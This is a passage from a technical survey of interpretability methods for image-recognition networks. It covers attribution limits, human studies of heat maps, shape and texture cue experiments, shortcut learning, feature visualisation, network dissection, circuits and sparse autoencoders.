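Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½, so in the worst case the attribution is no better than a coin.

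The proof needs two assumptions. First, the input must be able to vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline must include values outside the range of changes that the user is asking about. Second, the family of possible networks must be rich enough to combine either behaviour near the picture with a function made of two linear pieces everywhere else. Ordinary ReLU networks of reasonable size are rich enough.

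For linear models, most attribution methods still give the right answer. The plain gradient, which isn't complete, correctly shows whether the output is sensitive to small enough changes. The theorem doesn't apply to questions about replacing a patch entirely with the baseline, since the baseline then lies inside the range of changes. It also doesn't show that the networks people train are as awkward as network B. Bilodeau and colleagues partly address this last point by proving that, even for a simple family of curves with random coefficients, the sign of the attribution is wrong at least a quarter of the time.

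The paper also reports experiments with trained networks. On image data, integrated gradients, SHAP, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME all performed close to random guessing. These experiments tested single pixels, which seldom matter much on their own, so they are weaker evidence about the large red patches that people read in a heat map. The paper recommends deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the network many times on suitably altered inputs, such as the bicycle image with the wall covered.

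Two later papers prove similar limits in different ways. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features fail even for very simple functions if the features are correlated, and suggests scoring groups of features together. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves, with the proof checked in the proof language Lean, that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features carry overlapping information. Two equally accurate models may rely on different features, and then no single ranking is right for both. The paper works through decision trees and linear models, but neighbouring pixels also carry overlapping information.

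### Whether heat maps help people

A map's results on these tests don't determine whether it helps people, so some studies give people a task with right and wrong answers.

In 2021 Giang Nguyen and colleagues showed 320 lay people and 11 experts photographs labeled by a network and asked whether each label was correct. Some participants also saw a heat map, and others saw the most similar photographs from the training set. The heat maps were no more effective than the similar photographs. When the task was to tell breeds of dog apart, people with heat maps did worse than the network alone. The maps' automatic scores were also poor predictors of how much the maps helped people.

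HIVE, a 2022 study by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, tested Grad-CAM and three networks with built-in explanations on nearly 1,000 people. Participants tended to believe a prediction when they saw an explanation for it, even if the prediction was wrong, and they couldn't reliably use the explanations to tell right predictions from wrong ones.

Julien Colin and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, found heat maps more useful for some tasks. Their 1,150 participants studied photographs with a network's answers and, in most groups, heat maps, then predicted its answers for new photographs. Heat maps helped when the network distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, and when it sorted leaves by details that most people don't know. They didn't help people predict the mistakes of an ImageNet classifier. One plausible reason is that in the first two tasks, participants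 only needed to learn which part of the image the network used. A network that confuses two kinds of fox may rely on the animal whether its answer is right or wrong, so the map would highlight the same area either way.

Other studies measure only whether people like the maps. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) showed 65 graduate students gradient maps from three versions of the same classifiers. The first had ordinary training, the second was trained to resist small malicious changes to the picture (adversarial training), and the third had adversarial training plus a smoothing step inside the network. On a scale of 1 to 5, the students rated their trust in the classification based on each map, and the averages were 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14, in that order. In a separate vote on which map was easiest to understand, 58% chose the smoothed version and 15%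 the ordinary one.

The students in this study did not have to predict anything, so their ratings measure plausibility. The paper's other measurements show how much plausibility can differ from faithfulness. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs that supplied half of the test pictures, the ROAD score of the gradient maps rose only from 0.20 for the ordinary network to 0.24 for the smoothed one. Accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 90.9% to 80.8%, so the students trusted the smoothed network's classifications more even though it made about twice as many mistakes.

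## Which visual cues object recognition networks rely on

A heat map shows where a network found evidence but not what the evidence was, so researchers also test cues, which are visible properties such as shape, texture and colour. They change one cue in an image, keep the others as constant as possible, and check whether the network's label changes. With a photograph of a cat, they might remove the colour, smooth away the fur, or keep the outline and replace the fur with elephant skin.

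### Shape against texture

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, used this approach to test whether convolutional networks (CNNs) assemble edges into parts and parts into whole shapes, or mostly recognise textures. Textures are patterns, such as fur, that look much the same all over a surface.

The team first tested people and four networks on black silhouettes and line drawings, which have almost no texture. The networks did much worse than the people, but this didn't establish that they rely on texture, because networks trained on photographs tend to do badly on any unfamiliar kind of picture.

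They therefore made pictures in which the two cues disagreed. Their method, style transfer, takes one photograph for its layout and another for its texture, and adjusts a new picture until its activations in a trained network resemble both. For the texture, it matches the sums

G_kl = Σ_ij A^k_ij A^l_ij

where A^k_ij is the activation of filter k at position (i, j). Because each sum runs over all positions, it records which filters respond together but not where. The team made 1,280 such pictures from 16 categories, including a cat with elephant skin. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions told them that there was no right or wrong answer.

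The main measure was

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, while ResNet-50 had one of 22.1%. The other three networks scored between 17% and 43%. The measure excludes answers that matched neither cue, which were common for both people and networks.

The team then replaced the texture of every ImageNet photograph with that of a randomly chosen painting. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%, so the architecture doesn't force a preference for texture. Training on ImageNet seems to encourage it. Networks that could only combine evidence from patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right label among their five best guesses for 70% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. When the team trained and tested such networks on the painted versions, they managed this for only 10%.

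However, the conflict pictures may have favoured texture, because style transfer spreads the texture over the whole picture, including the background, while the shape takes up only part of it. Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, painted the background white and found that the shape bias of an ordinary ResNet-50 rose from 21% to 66%. When they also halved the object's width and height, which halves the length of its outline but quarters its textured area, the shape bias was 88%. The network was the same throughout, so a figure like 22% depends on the test pictures as well as the network.

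Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that people often disagreed about which texture a conflict picture contained. Agreement was 0.29 for texture and 0.73 for shape, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They also object to measuring shape bias as a ratio, because a network that identifies the shape in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2% gets the same score as one that identifies them in 80% and 20%.

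### Removing one cue at a time

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) raises three objections to the 2018 experiment. First, the images had textured backgrounds. Second, the textures also carried colour and pieces of shape. The bottle "texture", for example, was a picture of many bottles side by side. Third, the human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

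Their own experiment weakened one cue at a time instead of setting cues against each other. They used 800 photographs, 50 from each of 16 categories. To disrupt global shape, they cut each photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6 by 6 grid, with pieces about 37 pixels wide, also disrupted local shape, such as the outline of an ear. A filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges reduced texture, and conversion to grey removed colour. Twenty people saw one version of each photograph for 200 milliseconds and chose either a category name from a list or "not clear".

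The table shows accuracy on the altered photographs as a percentage of accuracy on the originals. ConvNeXtV2 is a newer convolutional network. CLIP is trained to match pictures with their captions, and the version used here is a vision transformer.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
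| ResNet-50, newer training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95 | 65 | 93 | 97 |
| CLIP | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. But the alterations behind the 80% and 28% figures weren't equally strong, which makes the comparison less direct. By the team's own measures, a smoothing filter nearly identical to the one used in the test left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape. Removing the rest of the texture might have reduced ResNet-50's performance much further.

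Shuffling also adds straight edges between the pieces. To check their effect, the team drew similar grid lines on unshuffled photographs. With an 8 by 8 grid, the lines alone reduced ResNet-50's accuracy to 54%, and shuffling reduced it to 7%. The lines therefore account for a good part of the drop at that grid size, but not all of it.

The choice of photographs is another weakness. For most categories, the team used those that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently. Such photographs probably contain several strong cues at once, so a network can lose one and still classify them correctly. When the team tested a ResNet-50 on all 1,000 ImageNet categories, it lost an average of 38% of its accuracy with reduced texture and 76% with disrupted local shape. Local shape still mattered more in 88% of the categories, but the loss from reducing texture was nearly double the earlier 20%. Some of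 that increase may be due to the harder task, which includes telling apart breeds of dog.

The gap between people and the newer networks also depends on the scoring rule. Burgert and colleagues accepted a network's answer only if its probability was above 0.5. When they instead accepted the most probable category, ConvNeXtV2 scored 75% with disrupted local shape, about the same as people, while the basic ResNet-50 scored 36%. The newer training methods cut out or mix patches of the training photographs, so the newer networks may have done better partly because they had already seen cut-up pictures.

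### Preference, dependence and sufficiency

The measurements in the 2018 and 2025 papers can be consistent even though the papers' titles contradict each other. Suppose a network gives a label 2 points for matching texture and 1.5 for matching shape, and picks the label with the most points. For an image of a cat with elephant skin, "elephant" gets 2 points and "cat" gets 1.5. The network follows texture in every such conflict, so its shape bias is 0%. If someone smooths away the fur in an ordinary photograph of a cat, "cat" still gets 1.5 points and no other label gets any, so the network keeps 100% of its accuracy without texture.

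The conflict experiment measures preference, or which cue a network follows when two cues conflict. The suppression experiment measures dependence, or how much accuracy falls when a cue is removed from an otherwise ordinary photograph. Dependence is more useful for predicting how a classifier will do on blurred photographs, while preference matters more when an object's shape and texture conflict, as in a toy cat made of grey leather. The 2018 results are evidence that networks prefer texture in pictures that contain a lot of it, and the 2025 results are evidence that they depend strongly on how small details are arranged.

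The two papers also define texture and shape differently. Geirhos and colleagues allow a texture to contain small shapes if they repeat, while Burgert and colleagues count such shapes as local shape. Both sets of results are consistent with a network that uses a lot of local detail, but it can't be using only tiny patches, because ResNet-50 did badly when pieces of the image 37 pixels wide were intact but out of place.

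Kim and colleagues measure a third quantity, sufficiency, by showing networks one cue without the other. They prepared pictures of ten kinds of object with a distinctive shape, such as clocks, and ten with a distinctive texture, such as strawberries. Their score for each cue is

sensitivity = (1/N) Σ_i 1/r_i

where r_i is the position of the correct label in the network's ranking of all its labels for picture i. A correct label in second place counts as 0.5, and one in hundredth place as 0.01. Texture accounted for 49% of ResNet-50's combined score, compared with a texture preference of 77% on the conflict pictures. Among networks with this architecture, those with higher sensitivity to either cue tended to be more accurate on ImageNet.

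An even split on this test doesn't show which cue a network would rely on more in a single photograph, since the clocks and the strawberries are different objects. The test also showed a preference for shape in two families of large general models, OpenCLIP and DINOv2. Together with CLIP's results in the table, this suggests that the 22% from 2018 is a poor guide to the models in use in 2026.

The cues that networks rely on also vary with the task. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 from scratch on aerial photographs, reducing texture hurt performance more than it did with everyday photographs. Networks trained on medical images depended more on colour, which makes sense for stained blood cells.

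### Cues that have nothing to do with the object

Besides an object's shape, texture and colour, a network can rely on cues outside the object, such as the brick wall behind a bicycle. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the task. Researchers call reliance on a shortcut a Clever Hans error, after a horse that seemed to understand questions. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans relied on the questioners' facial expressions and couldn't answer when no face was visible. Ordinary accuracy tests tend to miss such errors because the test photographs usually contain the same shortcut as the training photographs.

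The best-known case in object recognition comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which studied two classifiers for PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of photographs with 20 kinds of object. For one classifier, heat maps from relevance propagation highlighted the lower left corner of some horse photographs, where a line of text credited the photograph's owner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had this source tag. Erasing the tag from such a photograph made the classifier miss the horse, and adding it to a photograph of a sports car made the classifier detect a horse there.

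This classifier was a pipeline that summarised SIFT descriptors and passed them to a linear classifier, not an end-to-end network. The other classifier was a network pretrained on ImageNet, and erasing the tag hardly affected it. Their scores for horses were almost the same (80.5 and 81.6 out of 100), so the scores did not reveal that one classifier relied on the tag. However, in *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020), an end-to-end network trained to distinguish these horse photographs from ImageNet pictures also responded to the tags, as well as to the hurdles that the horses were jumping.

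Lapuschkin and colleagues' network relied on a different shortcut. The team had padded photographs into squares by repeating the border pixels, which usually added a strip of plain blue sky to pictures of aeroplanes. The network used this strip as evidence for "aeroplane". People had inspected heat maps for all 20 categories without noticing the shortcut. The team found it with a program that groups similar heat maps, so that a person can check a few groups instead of thousands of pictures. Changing the padding method then strongly affected the network's output.

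The paper demonstrates these errors but doesn't repair the classifiers. *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015), which had already examined the horse photographs, recommends choosing another model or adding photographs that make the shortcut useless. Removing only the tags might not have been enough, because the pipeline also recognised some horses by the hurdles.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced LIME, contains an often-cited example of a classifier that was deliberately trained to tell wolves from huskies by the snow around them. The researchers chose 20 training photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, then trained a simple classifier on the activations of an early layer of an existing network. On 60 new photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom.

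"Why Should I Trust You?" tested LIME explanations on 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. The students first saw ten answers from a classifier that labeled pictures as wolves or huskies. Two of the answers were wrong. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After they saw LIME explanations for the same pictures, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. But every student answered the same questions twice and there was no comparison group, so some of the change may have come from seeing the pictures again. The students also had an easier task than people usually face, because one conspicuous cue, the snow, explained all the answers.

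Zhang and Zhu describe a shortcut in a network that estimated attributes of faces. The network seemed to recognise lipstick, but its lipstick score hardly changed when researchers covered the mouth or pasted in a different one. Heat maps highlighted other parts of the face, such as the eyes, perhaps because people who wear lipstick often wear eye make-up too.

To find such errors systematically, the researchers asked people which attributes should be related, for example lipstick and heavy make-up but not lipstick and black hair. They compared the answers with the relationships extracted from the network's layers. Conflicts pointed to possible shortcuts. The method finds errors but doesn't repair them, and it depends on people knowing which relationships are real.

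### Shortcuts in models trained without labels

Many recent recognition systems start from a general model trained without category labels, for instance by matching pictures with captions. The model turns each picture into a vector, and engineers train a small classifier on those vectors for their own task. If the general model relies on a shortcut, this can affect every classifier trained on its vectors.

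Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, tested this with chest X-rays. They took vectors from PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to medical images, and trained a classifier to detect COVID-19. Its accuracy was 88.6%, averaged over positive and negative cases. The X-rays came from two collections, one large and uniform with no COVID cases, the other small and mixed. The classifier got every test picture from the first collection right, but in the second it wrongly reported COVID in 40% of the negative X-rays. (That is only ten of 25 pictures, so the percentage is rough.)

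To find the cause, they examined why PubMedCLIP treated two X-rays as similar. It measures similarity as

Σ_k Φ_k(x) · Φ_k(x′)

where Φ_k(x) is number k in the vector for picture x. An extension of relevance propagation divides this sum among pairs of regions, one from each picture. For pairs of COVID X-rays, the highest scores linked pieces of text printed on both images. The classifier may have used other differences between the collections as well, since every picture from the first was negative. Kauffmann and colleagues report no repaired version of the X-ray model.

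They did repair a similar error in the original CLIP, which treated two photographs of garbage trucks as similar because both had a logo in the corner. A classifier for eight kinds of truck, built on CLIP's vectors, was right 85.0% of the time on the original photographs, but only 80.5% when the team added the logo to all of them. After the team removed the channels that responded most to text from an early layer, the classifier was right 85.2% of the time on the original photographs and 85.0% on those with the logo. Removing these channels suits a truck classifier, but it would probably harm one that has to read shop signs.

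Photographs of fish often include the person who caught the fish, and the general models responded mainly to the person. Two of them, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, learn by matching different crops of the same photograph. On a rebalanced set in which every picture contained a person, accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% with SimCLR and from 83.1% to 75.6% with Barlow Twins. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute this reliance on people more to the training method than to the photographs, because a person in the middle of a picture appears in most crops and is therefore an easy feature to match. They don't propose a fix for this case.

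Models that look for factory defects relied on a less visible shortcut, fine pixel noise. When the team shrank the photographs with a better method that removes such noise, a simple detector that compares pixels missed 26% of the defects instead of 4%. PatchCore, a detector that uses a trained network, fell from 0.92 to 0.85 in F1 score, which combines missed defects and false alarms and is 1 at best. Blurring the input restored the performance of both detectors, and PatchCore then scored 0.97 with the old shrinking method and 0.96 with the new one.

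Both repairs required someone to identify the shortcut first. *Efficient Unsupervised Shortcut Learning Detection and Mitigation in Transformers* (Kuhn, Sadiya and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that finds shortcuts in transformers with little human labelling. The method improved accuracy both on average and on the groups of pictures that the shortcuts had caused the models to misclassify.

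## Reading the features and circuits inside image networks

To remove the logo shortcut from CLIP, Kauffmann and colleagues first had to find the channels inside the network that responded to text. Other researchers do this kind of work for its own sake. They pick a part of the network, try to find out what it responds to, and trace how it influences other parts. Unlike a heat map, which explains a single decision about a single photograph, a correct description of a unit should hold for every photograph.

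### Drawing a picture that excites a unit

Feature visualisation is a way of generating a picture that makes a chosen unit as active as possible. The calculation resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the pixels change. A program starts from random noise and repeatedly moves each pixel in the direction that raises the activation a_k of unit k:

x ← x + η · ∂a_k/∂x

If the unit responds to wheels, the noise should gradually turn into something like wheels. In practice, this simple version tends to produce a noisy pattern that excites the unit but means nothing to a person. Researchers therefore subtract a penalty R(x) for unnatural pictures and maximise

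a_k(x) − λ R(x)

Researchers may also shift and rotate the picture slightly between steps, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced several penalties that made the pictures easier to recognise. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, published pictures for every channel of GoogLeNet, an image classifier also known as InceptionV1. Because people chose the penalties to make the pictures look better, a clear picture of a wheel may be partly a product of the penalty, not only of what the unit responds to.

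Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether these generated pictures help people predict what a unit does. Participants saw nine pictures that strongly activated a channel of InceptionV1 and nine that activated it very little, then chose which of two new photographs activated it more. They were right 82% of the time with generated pictures, compared with 50% for guessing. With ordinary ImageNet photographs, which the team had included only as a baseline, participants were right 92% of the time and answered almost four seconds faster.

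Experts did no better than lay people. The photographs had one advantage, since they were the same kind of picture as the ones participants had to judge. But people who want to understand a classifier usually want to know how it treats photographs, so the comparison is fair for that purpose.

### Whether larger networks are easier to read

A larger network has more units, so it might not need to store several features in the same unit. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this idea by running the same task on nine networks, with 767 randomly chosen units and more than 1,900 online participants. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to a ConvNeXt with 89 million. Some had learned from about a million photographs and others from 400 million.

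When shown photographs as examples, people were right about 80% of the time for all nine networks. No network was easier to read than GoogLeNet, and the newest designs scored slightly worse. The largest of these networks is small by 2026 standards, so the result may not hold for current general models, but it gives no reason to expect units to become clearer as networks grow.

The 80% figure also came from the easiest possible test, which used the photographs that activated each unit most and least in all of ImageNet. For two of the networks, the team repeated the test with slightly less extreme photographs, from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Accuracy fell sharply when the examples were photographs, and almost to chance when they were generated pictures. People had learned to recognise the pictures that activated a unit most strongly, but had learned little about how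 it responded to others.

### How a visualisation can mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built a network whose visualisations have nothing to do with how it treats photographs. Suppose unit F responds to feathers and unit D to doughnuts. The team trained a small classifier E that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for the kind of picture that appears during feature visualisation. They then combined the three into a new unit A, in a way that can be written as

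B = ReLU(D − kE), C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E)), A = B + C

where k is a large number, say 100. For a photograph of a feather with F = 5 and D = 0, E is 1, so B is 0, C is 5 and A is 5. During feature visualisation E is 0, so C is 0 and A equals D. The optimiser therefore draws a doughnut for a unit that responds only to feathers in photographs. When the team did this to every unit in the last layer of InceptionV1, its accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

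Nobody is likely to build such a circuit by accident, so the team also examined an unaltered InceptionV1. They visualised the output units, each of which stands for a known category, and fed the pictures back through the network. If the picture for "cat" shows what the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate much the same units as photographs of cats. But in the first two thirds of the layers, its activations resembled those for photographs of cats no more than the activations for photographs of other categories did. The similarity rose only in the last third. Some difference in the earliest layers would be harmless, since a generated picture has strange colours and no real background, but it is harder to dismiss in the middle layers, which supposedly respond to parts of objects. The experiment covered one visualisation method and one network.

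Geirhos and colleagues also proved that this kind of picture can't guarantee that we understand a unit. A perfect visualisation shows which input activates the unit most. Suppose a unit outputs 1 for a complete wheel and 0 for a blank wall. Those two extremes don't tell us whether it outputs 0.9 or 0.1 for half a wheel. The proof covers neural networks and even some much simpler functions. It concerns the worst case, and real units may be more predictable. But people performed near chance on slightly less extreme photographs, which suggests that the problem also occurs in practice. They recommend using visualisations to form ideas about a network and other methods to confirm them.

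### Matching units to named concepts

Network dissection replaces a person's impression of a unit with a measurement. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, used a collection of images called Broden, in which people had outlined objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. For each unit, a program finds the threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images. It enlarges the unit's grid to the size of the image and marks the area above the threshold. Then it compares this marked area M with the area G that people labelled with a concept c:

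IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k ∩ G_c| / Σ |M_k ∪ G_c|

The sums run over all images. D-RISE uses the same overlap measure for boxes. Suppose a unit's marked areas cover 10,000 pixels, the outlines of wheels cover 14,000, and 4,000 pixels belong to both. The score is 4,000 / (10,000 + 14,000 − 4,000) = 0.2. The program gives the unit the label with the highest score, if that score is above a minimum.

The fixed threshold puts large concepts at a disadvantage. If sky covered 5% of all pixels, a unit that marked 0.5% of them could score only about 0.1, even if every marked pixel was sky. The method also can't find a concept that is missing from Broden. *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units* (2021) describes a later extension that searches for logical combinations of labels, such as "wheel or coin". These combinations can describe a polysemantic unit more accurately than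 any single word.

One result suggests that some single units have a special status. When the researchers rotated a layer's activations, so that each new unit was a mixture of the old ones, fewer concepts matched a unit. If the matches were accidental, rotation should have made no difference. However, *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) points out that only about a quarter of the concepts in the collection matched any unit. It also objects that an overlap score doesn't show whether the network uses a "wheel" unit to recognise things with wheels.

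### Removing units

Ablation tests whether a network relies on a particular component. A researcher removes the component, usually by fixing its activation at zero or at its average value, and measures what the network can no longer do. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) removed units from a 512-unit layer of a network that classifies scenes. Removing the four units that mattered most for ski resorts reduced accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0%, where guessing would give 50%. Removing the 20 most important reduced it to 53.5%. Over all 365 kinds of scene, accuracy fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%.

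*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reports that removing one unit seldom reduces overall accuracy much but can severely reduce accuracy on a few categories. Researchers who look only at overall accuracy could therefore conclude that single units hardly matter.

Ablation, like covering parts of a photograph, can cause errors simply because it produces values the network did not receive in training. If a unit's activation is almost always around 3, the later layers may fail because they have never received a zero from it. Replacing the activation with its average or median makes this less likely. Ablation also shows only that a unit matters for ski resorts, not what it does. The unit might detect snow or suppress "beach", and the drop in accuracy would look much the same.

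### A car detector and its weights

Weights can show what a unit does with its inputs. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed that networks contain meaningful features, that understandable groups of connections, called circuits, link these features, and that similar features and circuits appear in different networks. Their evidence comes largely from InceptionV1.

One of its units responds to cars. Units in the layer below respond to car windows, car bodies and wheels. The connections between the two layers are convolutional filters, so each position has a separate weight. Windows raise the car unit's activation if they are near the top of its field of view and lower it if they are near the bottom. Wheels raise the activation near the bottom and lower it near the top. The car body raises it, especially in the lower part of the field of view.

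A simplified version with invented weights and only two rows shows how this works:

| | Window | Body | Wheel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | +1 | +0.5 | −1 |
| Bottom row | −1 | +0.5 | +1 |

In this example, the constant term is −2 and each part has an activation of 1 where it is present. An upright car has windows at the top, wheels at the bottom and a body in both rows, so the sum is 1 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 1. An upside-down car gives −1 − 1 + 1 − 2 = −3, which the ReLU turns into 0. A bicycle has wheels at the bottom but no windows or body, so it gets 1 − 2 = −1, which also becomes 0. The table gives a rule (windows above wheels, with a body) whose predictions a researcher can test on new pictures.

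Curve detectors work in a similar way. A unit that detects a long curve receives positive weights from units for shorter curves that lie along it, and negative weights from units for curves that bend the opposite way. Other units combine curves into circles. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested their understanding by writing weights for curve detectors by hand. This comes close to what Lillicrap and Kording asked for, although it covers detecting curves rather than recognizing cats.

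The car example also shows how quickly such accounts become complicated. In the next layer, the network spreads information about cars over several units that mainly respond to dogs, rather than keeping a separate car unit. This looks like superposition.

### Were the examples hand-picked?

InceptionV1 has thousands of units, and a few attractive circuits might not represent the rest. There is some evidence against this worry for single units. Borowski and colleagues compared channels that earlier researchers had singled out as easy to interpret with channels chosen at random. People did slightly better on the hand-picked channels, but the difference could have been due to chance. The sample was small, and the test used only the most extreme photographs, so it couldn't show whether the hand-picked channels were easier to understand in general.

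There is no similar check for circuits. The car unit has hundreds of other inputs, and a correct explanation of three of them could still leave out much of what determines its activation. To answer the objection, researchers need to describe features across a whole network without choosing the best ones, and measure how much of the network's behaviour the description explains. Recent work on sparse autoencoders attempts both.

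### How a sparse autoencoder works

In the earlier example of superposition, a layer with two units stored wheel, brick and fur as three arrows. Someone who knows the arrows can describe the activation (0.5, 0.87) as one wheel plus one brick. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that is trained to find such arrows from many activations, without anyone specifying which features to look for.

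Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied one to a network that tells 70 families of aircraft apart. At each of 49 positions in a photograph, the chosen layer produces a list x of 768 numbers. The encoder turns it into a list z of 8,192 numbers, the sparse code:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

Each number in z is the strength of one candidate feature, and most should be zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original activation:

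x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the arrow of one feature, so the decoder adds up the arrows in the proportions that the code specifies. Training minimises

L = mean squared difference between x̂ and x + λ · mean |z|

The first term penalizes errors in the copy, and the second penalizes every active feature, with a weight set by λ. A common variant, TopK, drops the second penalty and keeps only the k largest numbers in the code. Sharma's autoencoder reproduced 99.8% of the variation in the layer's activations on test photographs.

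An autoencoder can copy activations accurately without finding the network's own features. With the three arrows, the code for a wheel and a brick has two entries of 1, which add up to 2. If the autoencoder has room for a fourth arrow and learns one at (0.5, 0.87), meaning "wheel in front of bricks", it can describe the same activation with a single entry of 1. Both codes give a perfect copy, but the second adds up to less. If bicycles often lean against brick walls, training may therefore favour the combined feature even if the network treats wheels and bricks separately.

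Sharma found features for the cockpits of old warplanes, the windows of business jets and the struts between the wings of biplanes. Other features were mixed, including one that responded mainly to rear landing gear but sometimes to engines, and only on the Boeing 737.

### Features in vision transformers

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) covers whole networks in this way. The researchers trained TopK autoencoders on the vectors that pass from layer to layer in three vision transformers: an ordinary ImageNet classifier, CLIP and DINOv2. They then labelled 200 features per layer by hand, about 6,600 in all.

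The early layers mostly had features for colours, lines and other simple patterns. One feature responded to L-shaped corners, but only when the corner fitted inside one of the squares that the transformer cuts the picture into. Deeper layers had features for objects and their parts, such as one in layer 5 for the foreheads of various animals. Some features responded to a position, such as a particular row of squares, whatever the picture showed there.

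The transformers also had curve detectors. To check them, the researchers drew curves at many angles and recorded each feature's response. Each detector responded most strongly to a particular angle, and together they covered all angles. Tracing one detector backwards showed that colour-contrast features fed line detectors, which fed the curve detector, much as in InceptionV1. This is some of the better evidence that very different networks can develop similar circuits.

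In a blind comparison, the researchers and 16 people without relevant expertise rated visualisations of features and of ordinary units. Both groups found features easier to interpret than units in every layer. The middle layers, which had features such as the narrow gap between two objects, were the hardest to interpret.

### How much survives in the replacement

The same study linked features into circuits by estimating how much each one influenced the answer through a feature in the next layer. If m is the score of the label relative to the average label, u is an earlier feature and d a later one, the estimate is

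I(u → d) = (∂m/∂d) · (∂d/∂u) · (u − u′)

where u′ is the usual (median) value of u. Suppose a "round fruit" feature is 2 above its usual value. If raising it by 1 raises a "Granny Smith" feature by 0.5, and raising that by 1 raises the score by 3, the connection is worth 3 × 0.5 × 2 = 3. A program starts at the last layer, picks the features that matter most for the label, then picks those that matter most for the chosen ones, and so on back to the first layer. For a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, a circuit with three features per layer begins with green, adds roundness in layer 6 and round fruit by layer 8, and reaches a feature specific to Granny Smiths in layer 9.

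To measure how much of the network's behaviour a circuit explains, the researchers set every feature outside it to its usual value:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(everything) − m(nothing))

If the full network gives a score of 10, the circuit 8, and a network with every feature at its usual value 2, the circuit recovers 6 of the 8 points between the lowest score and the full network's, so its faithfulness is 75%. On 1,500 photographs, faithfulness averaged 94.1% for the ordinary classifier, 85.1% for DINOv2 and 82.3% for CLIP. Circuits built the same way from ordinary units averaged 61.4%, 42.8% and 32.4%.

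These figures are shares of a label's score, not classification accuracy. They are also averages over circuits of many sizes, from none of the features to all of them, so they don't show that three features per layer account for 94% of the score. Even randomly chosen features reached about 30%. Circuits can also include an error term, which contains whatever the autoencoder failed to reproduce and can't be interpreted. The method follows features from one layer to the next but doesn't explain what the attention and feedforward steps between layers do.

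Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, did measure accuracy. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but instead of copying an activation, it takes the input of a feedforward network and predicts its output. It can therefore take that network's place. In a cross-layer transcoder, the sparse features z_i of layer i can contribute to the output of their own layer and of all later ones:

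ŷ_j = Σ_{i ≤ j} z_i W_dec^(i→j)

The team replaced feedforward networks in CLIP and left the attention steps unchanged. The table shows the percentage of photographs from 100 ImageNet categories that a 12-layer version classified correctly.

| Layers with replacement | Class token only | All tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4 | 80.4 |
| Last two | 80.7 | 80.6 |
| Last five | 80.7 | 80.4 |
| Last nine | 80.8 | 75.4 |
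| All twelve | 80.9 | 68.9 |

Replacing everything with transcoders lowered accuracy by 11.5 percentage points. The transcoders had learned from the original network's activations, but in the replacement each one received the slightly wrong outputs of those before it, so errors built up. The loss also depends on the network. In a version of CLIP that cuts pictures into smaller squares, the best transcoder lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points, from 84.3% to 83.1%.

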